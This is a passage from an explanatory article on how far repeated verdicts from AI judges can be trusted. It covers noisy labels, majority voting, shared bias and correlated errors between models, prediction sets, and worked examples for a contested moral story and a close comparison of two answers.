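Those two figures are not directly comparable. The 8.3% includes any case where one of three verdicts differed from the other two, while the 7.5% is how often one new verdict differed from the majority of three. With two possible verdicts, rerunning an unedited story would give a different verdict from that majority only about 3% to 6% of the time, so trivial edits probably did change some verdicts. For GPT-4.1, 7.3% of verdicts changed after the edits, when we would expect only 1% to 3% to change from rerunning. For DeepSeek V3,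 8.2% changed, which rerunning alone could explain.

Rewording can change a verdict without acting through memory, though. A judge whose general rule takes account of who is telling the story would also change its verdict when the point of view changes. Some judges' verdicts also barely change with presentation, as Norman and colleagues' order swaps showed for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

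The effect of closeness to a memorised case is clearest in image classifiers. In *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, Englesson and Azizpour (2021) trained networks on data with varying proportions of wrong labels, then checked whether each network gave an image and an altered copy the same label. Networks trained on noisier labels did so less often, and the drop was largest for images that were mislabelled in training. The researchers compared only each network's most probable label, so sampling did not cause the inconsistency. One plausible reason is that a network memorises the wrong label for an exact image, and a small alteration makes it predict the right label instead.

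*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) tested language models fine-tuned on puzzles about who is lying. When a model had solved a puzzle with five or eight people, it was generally less likely to solve a slightly changed version if the original was in its training data. With three people, there was little difference. Some of the changes alter the puzzle's logic, so a model can fail by repeating an answer that is no longer right. That failure is a sign of memorisation, but it involves sticking to one verdict rather than giving inconsistent ones.

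The effect of noisier targets is clearest in Krestnikov's larger models. Models trained with random errors in half of the solutions assigned a probability of about 55% to the correct solution to a new problem, whereas models trained without errors assigned it 96% to 99%. Training stopped before the models had seen half of the data, so they had little opportunity to memorise individual problems.

These differences would matter a great deal for repeated answers. At a temperature of 1, two solutions sampled from those probabilities would match about 31% of the time for the 474-million-parameter model trained on errors, and 94% of the time for the one trained without them. (Both figures are calculated, and the first assumes that the wrong solutions share the remaining probability equally.)

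Noise doesn't always widen the spread. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives frequency matching for a flexible classifier with unlimited data. With limited data, a model may memorise the noisy labels and become more confident, as Liu and Lu's larger networks did. With stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, a network had to be larger to memorise the labels.

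### Other reasons for a wide spread

Missing context, unclear instructions and nearly equal options could each make a judge split its probability between verdicts, even if every training label was correct. They are therefore alternatives to noisy targets as explanations for the split. None of them adds the randomness needed for the verdict to change when the same request is repeated, so all three are compatible with sampling as the source of that randomness.

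Nearly equal options probably explain some of the verdict changes in Yagubyan's study. The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, and many questions with tiny gaps had high flip rates. But all 29 questions paired two good answers, and on 14 of them the judges changed only 2.9% of their verdicts on average. Similar scores alone therefore don't make verdicts inconsistent, perhaps because a ten-point scale is too coarse to show a clear preference between two answers that both deserve a 9.

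The evidence on instructions is harder to interpret. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions, without changing a word, from the user's message to the system prompt, which sets up the model's task. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts on 100 unedited stories, although it had been the most consistent of the four models on identical requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%. The sample overrepresented the rarer, less stable verdicts, which probably raised both figures. Since the instructions were equally clear in both places, the result shows sensitivity to the set-up. Testing the effect of clarity would require comparing vague instructions with precise ones that specify, for instance, whether good intentions excuse a person who causes harm.

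Researchers could test all three alternatives together by adding missing facts to the stories, making the instructions more precise and offering clearly unequal options, then counting the changed verdicts again. If the verdicts stopped changing, noisy targets would be an unlikely cause. If a judge's verdicts still changed on complete stories with obvious answers, noisy targets would become more plausible, because random labelling errors can affect easy cases too.

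### An experiment that could decide

Researchers can't control how companies train commercial judges, but they could train small judges of their own. They could start with invented disputes that follow a fixed rule: the narrator is at fault if he did at least two of three things, which are breaking a promise, causing harm and hiding what he did. Every dispute would state whether he did each one and come with the same instructions. This would rule out missing context and unclear instructions as explanations, and there would always be a right answer.

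The researchers would then reverse 5%, 20% or 40% of the training verdicts at random. Separately, they would vary how often each dispute appears:

- once, with one verdict;
- ten times, with the errors drawn afresh each time, so that its verdicts can conflict;
- ten times, with the same verdict each time, whether right or wrong.

Repetition makes a case easier to memorise even when its labels agree, so without the last arrangement we couldn't tell the effect of repetition from the effect of conflicting verdicts. The total number of training examples, the size of the model and the weight decay should be the same in all nine conditions. Training five models in each condition, from different random starting points, would show how much the results vary by chance.

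Each model would judge disputes from its training data, copies of those disputes with one irrelevant detail changed, and new disputes. It would answer with a single token, so differences between written explanations couldn't affect the verdict. The researchers would ask each question 50 times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and also ask ten paraphrases of it at each temperature. They would run everything on the same hardware with fixed batches to limit rounding differences.

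If a model reproduced the noise in its training verdicts exactly, this share of pairs of identical runs would differ:

| Training verdicts reversed | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 20% | 32% | 11% | 0% |
| 40% | 48% | 43% | 0% |

The combined explanation predicts roughly these figures for disputes that appeared in training with conflicting verdicts, and for new disputes if the model hasn't memorised its training cases. If a dispute appeared only once, or always with the same verdict, a model that memorised it should give nearly the same answer on every run, even when that answer is wrong. Its answers to new disputes might also vary less between runs than the table suggests, as we would expect from Liu and Lu's confident networks.

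Paraphrasing disputes at temperature zero would test the memory explanation. If memorised errors make a judge unsteady, paraphrasing a mislabelled dispute should change the verdict more often than paraphrasing a correctly labelled one. If it did not, memorised errors would not explain sensitivity to wording. If identical reruns at temperature 1 were equally steady at all three noise levels, even for disputes with conflicting verdicts, the combined explanation would be wrong about noisy targets.

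Krestnikov has come closest to running this experiment, by varying the number of wrong solutions per problem. With a second training set, which didn't pair a correct solution with a wrong one for every problem, an 86-million-parameter model put 59.4% of the probability on the correct solution, almost the same as the 59.0% with the first set. But problems also recurred in the second set, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Krestnikov's models always chose the most probable token when writing out answers, and Pham and colleagues, who compared conflicting with consistent training data, also used temperature zero. Neither Krestnikov nor Pham and colleagues reran identical prompts with sampling switched on, or compared such reruns with paraphrased prompts.

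Commercial judges have been post-trained, so a further stage would give all the models the same post-training and repeat the measurements. If models trained at different noise levels then gave similar results, noise in the original training data would poorly explain why the judges people use change their verdicts.

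## When can repeated AI verdicts be trusted?

Asking an AI judge the same question many times shows which verdict it gives most often, and how often. It doesn't show whether that verdict is right, because a judge biased towards the wrong verdict will give it in most runs. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but catching other errors requires changing the question, changing the judge or asking people.

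### What a majority vote recovers

Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the runs are independent, and the judge returns its favoured verdict with probability p. With an odd number of runs, n, the chance that the majority matches the favoured verdict is:

chance = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k greater than n ÷ 2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

| Number of runs | Favoured verdict has probability 0.9 | Favoured verdict has probability 0.6 |
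|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 75.3% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 97.9% |

Eleven runs are plenty for the first judge, but a majority vote over 11 runs of the second still returns its less common verdict one time in four.

If the favoured verdict is wrong, voting makes errors more likely. A single run of the 60–40 judge would be right 40% of the time, a majority vote over 11 runs 25% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 runs 2% of the time.

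How majority voting affects accuracy on a whole test depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. Two judges could each be right 70% of the time. If one has a 70% chance of being right on each question, a majority of 11 runs would be right 92% of the time. If the other is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting would leave its accuracy at 70%.

Real judges seem closer to the second kind. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled judges repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. The smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between a judge's errors on the same question from run to run was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for judges from the developer MiniMax.

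The same problem affects predictions. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had judges predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a product. Votes on the same test were so alike that 16 of them carried about as much information as two or three independent votes. The verdicts that passed the study's confidence filter came out the same in all 31 reruns, but according to the study, this agreement was not evidence that they were right.

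### Steady scores that are wrong

For numerical scores, the limit on repetition has a simple formula. If we average n independent runs, then on a given question:

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and a judge's scores average 8 (a bias of 2) with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error is 5 for one run (2² + 1²), 4.1 for the average of ten runs and 4.01 for the average of a hundred, because averaging doesn't reduce the 4 that comes from bias.

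*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found this pattern in two small judges that run on a local computer. Tiwari had GPT-2, an old, weak model, write 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people scored every response from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times using the same rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
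| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Correlation with human scores, all questions | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Factual questions | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Llama was the more self-consistent judge, but its scores were further from the human scores, differing by 27.7 points on average. That implies a mean squared error of at least 768. The published figures imply that variation between runs made up less than 3% of this error, so averaging more runs would hardly have reduced it.

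Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the gap, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. That is very high for a 100-point scale, perhaps because GPT-2's good answers are easy to tell from its bad ones. Response length doesn't explain the gap either, since controlling for it barely changed the correlations. The two judges' scores correlated more with each other (0.53) than either judge's did with the human ratings, so agreement between the judges would have been misleading too.

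Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, so their self-consistency is hard to compare with other results. Some score changes were also much larger than the average suggests. Llama changed its score on only eight responses, but the standard deviations imply that the differing score was typically about 20 points away from the other two.

### Asking the same person again

Averaging one person's repeated estimates has the same limit. In an experiment by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, people answered general knowledge questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly had to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again*, following a preregistered plan. Among 471 students who guessed again immediately,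 averaging reduced the mean squared error of the first guess by 8%, from 589 to 541.

Vul and Pashler found that averaging people's guesses helped more when they waited three weeks before answering again, presumably because they had forgotten their first answers. Steegen and colleagues got mixed results. Averaging improved on the first guess about as much with the delay as without it.

A second guess helps more if the person thinks about the question differently. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date historical events. Averaging in a plain second guess improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Other students had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why and then guess again, and they gained 4.1 points. Averaging with another student's guess gained 7.1. (Some of the difference between the first two figures may arise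 because people who are simply asked again often repeat their first number, which leaves nothing to average.)

The largest test used 1.2 million guesses from competitions at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging single guesses from two people. They fitted the formula above and estimated that averaging infinitely many guesses from one person would be only as accurate as averaging single guesses from about 1.6 to 2.1 people. Excluding the improvement from learning over time, the figure was about 1.5. People's biases varied about twice as much as the random errors in their guesses, and only guesses from other people could cancel those biases.

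Even a huge crowd can share a bias. In 2015, the geometric mean of all the guesses was still 86% too high, even though this kind of average suits quantities that people often overestimate many times over.

Averaging also makes AI models' estimates more accurate when those estimates vary. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for rough estimates of eight uncertain quantities. Averaging reduced the error both within a single model and across models, by up to 37 percentage points. An AI judge doesn't need a three-week delay between runs, but every run still has whatever bias the model learned in training.

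### Do different models make the same errors?

A second model is a better check than a second run only if it makes different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from their majority. The average correlation between two models' errors, r, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

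effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For nine models, this gives about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Ambiguous items explain only a little of the overlap in the judges' errors. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference, and having the judges reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

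Newer and more accurate models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three models' verdicts were worth 1.4 independent votes. Models from different leading developers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, although in that study the errors were noticeably more alike when the models came from the same developer.

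Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent votes help only if they are accurate enough. On the same comparisons, the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone were right 93.3% of the time. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Hossain and colleagues note that the number of effective votes measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

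Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ordinary language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by the decision model Jev. The study suggests possible causes, including similar training, conventions the rubric left unstated and disagreement among the human raters, but its data don't show which are responsible.

Variety still matters when judges discuss a case. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that deliberation improved the estimates of groups of different models, but not those of groups made up of copies of one model.

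### What each explanation implies

Repeating the question works well if a judge's verdict changes because it samples from a spread of answers. If random labelling mistakes caused that spread, the majority verdict is usually right, but voting won't remove a bias that the annotators shared.

A memorised error is more dangerous because it may return in all 101 runs, and more runs would only increase our confidence in it. Rewording the question may help reveal the error, as may changing a detail that should reverse the verdict. For instance, if the trolley problem is changed so that the trolley would hit nobody on its current track, a judge that still pulls the lever is probably repeating a familiar answer. Using a different judge helps only if it hasn't learned the same error, which is uncertain because many models learn from the same web pages.

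When people really disagree about a case, the report should show how opinion is spread. Suppose 60% of people say "no one at fault" in the tea story, 40% disagree, and a judge's probabilities match that split. A majority vote over 101 runs will return "no one at fault" about 98% of the time, making a divided opinion look settled. The spread of the judge's own verdicts is not a good guide to public opinion either. Ni and colleagues found that asking the model what share of people would choose each verdict usually works better.

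Setting the temperature to zero hides the information needed to tell these situations apart. If a judge answers with a single token, one run at temperature zero returns the verdict that would be most common across a very large number of runs at temperature 1. This takes far less compute, but it doesn't show how often the judge would return that verdict at temperature 1, and further runs at zero add little.

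A user can see the margin by reading the verdict's probability, if the provider reveals it, or by sampling repeated verdicts at temperature 1 with caching turned off. Sampling is better for a judge that writes an explanation before its verdict, because the probability reflects only the one explanation the judge happened to write.

### Prediction sets

If some human scores are available, prediction sets can show how far a judge's scores are from those that people would give, which repeated runs can't do. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) applied prediction sets to four judges that scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 5.

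The method first measures the gap between the judge's score and the human score on each calibration example. With 100 examples and a target of 90%, it sorts the gaps and takes the 91st smallest. If that gap is 1 and the judge gives a new summary a 4, the prediction set is every score within 1 of 4, which is 3, 4 and 5. As long as new summaries resemble the calibration examples, the set will contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an earlier application, notes that the method needs no retraining and no assumptions about how the scores are distributed. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends it to several judges.

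On average, Gupta and Kumar's sets contained about three of the five possible scores for relevance and almost all five for fluency. A user could therefore learn very little from a judge's fluency score about what score people would give, however often the judge repeated it.

The sets are less useful for deciding which individual scores to trust. Gupta and Kumar propose accepting a score if its set contains one or two values and considering human review if it contains all five. They report a correlation of 0.58 between set width and the judge's error. But that figure pools all four criteria, and some criteria have both wider sets and larger errors. Within each criterion, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34.

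This is because each judge has one fixed gap per criterion, so the width of a set depends only on the score. With a gap of 1, a score of 3 always gets a set of three values, and a score of 5 always gets two because the scale ends there. The proposed rule would then accept every score of 1 or 5, including the wrong ones. Gupta and Kumar suggest that using the judge's confidence could make the sets more informative. The spread of the judge's repeated scores might serve the same purpose, by widening the set when those scores vary more.

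### A contested moral case

Someone who wants an AI verdict on the tea story should first look for missing facts. If it matters whether the girlfriend had previously asked the man to watch her caffeine, the user should add that fact or, if they don't know it, test a version of the story with each answer. "Not enough information" should be one of the possible verdicts.

The user then writes a few versions with the same facts and runs each one ten times at temperature 1, in a new session each time, with two judges from different developers. It is best to record the verdict by person (the man, the girlfriend, both or no one), because "narrator" means someone else when the girlfriend tells the story. The results might look like these invented ones:

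| Version of the story | First judge blames no one | Second judge blames no one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reworded | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Without the man's closing question | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Told by the girlfriend | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Pooling the first judge's runs would give a majority of 29 to 11 but hide the most important result, that the judge's verdict depends on who tells the story. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 9 and 3 only about one time in 50. More precise instructions might resolve this, but more runs of the original would not. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven judges and found that detailed instructions made them steadier when the wording of the prompt changed.

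A fair report would give the temperature and the counts for each version and judge. It would say that both judges usually blame no one, but that the first usually blames someone when the girlfriend tells the story. It could also include each judge's estimate of how people would split, and any real votes. It should not describe nine matching verdicts out of ten as a 90% chance of being right.

A person should make the decision when the verdict depends on who describes the case or on a missing fact, when the judges consistently disagree, or when the outcome would seriously affect someone. That person needs to see the number of votes for each verdict and the best argument for it, because the majority verdict alone would hide how contested the case is. High-stakes cases need a human decision even when the judges are unanimous, since Kohli found that unanimous judges can be wrong.

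### A close comparison of two answers

To choose the better of two chatbot answers, the user should first test the judge on comparisons that trusted people have already settled. If it does badly on those, repeating its verdicts wastes money. If it does well, the user can run the new comparison ten times with answer A first and ten times with answer B first.

Suppose the judge picks A in nine of the ten runs where A comes first and in three of the ten where it comes second. A wins 12–8 overall, but whichever answer came first won 16 of the 20 runs. This result should be reported as a tie, along with the judge's strong position bias. If A instead wins eight runs in the first order and seven in the second, it wins 15 of the 20. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's underlying preference for A is about 53% to 89%, so the judge probably does prefer A, though the margin is uncertain.

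The next check is whether the preference depends on something irrelevant, such as length. The user can add filler to the losing answer and ask the judge again. Yang and colleagues measured the bias from such padding at 55% for Qwen3 1.7B and roughly 13% for the MiniMax judges.

A second judge should then be given both orders too. It may be worth changing its other settings as well as the model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of different models were less biased when their other settings also varied, at least for rating sentiment and toxicity. If the two judges disagree, their records on the settled comparisons show which deserves more weight.

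The report should give each judge's wins in each answer order. If the winner changes with the order, or the interval for the win rate includes 50%, "no clear difference" is an acceptable result when little depends on the choice. If a prize or a product launch depends on it, a person should compare the answers without seeing which one the judges preferred.

Someone ranking two systems over many such comparisons should treat each comparison as one observation, however many votes it received. Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant winner in 79% of 100-comparison samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each comparison as one observation. For identifying the better system with 1,000 requests, judging 500 different comparisons once in each order is usually more informative than judging 100 comparisons ten times each.
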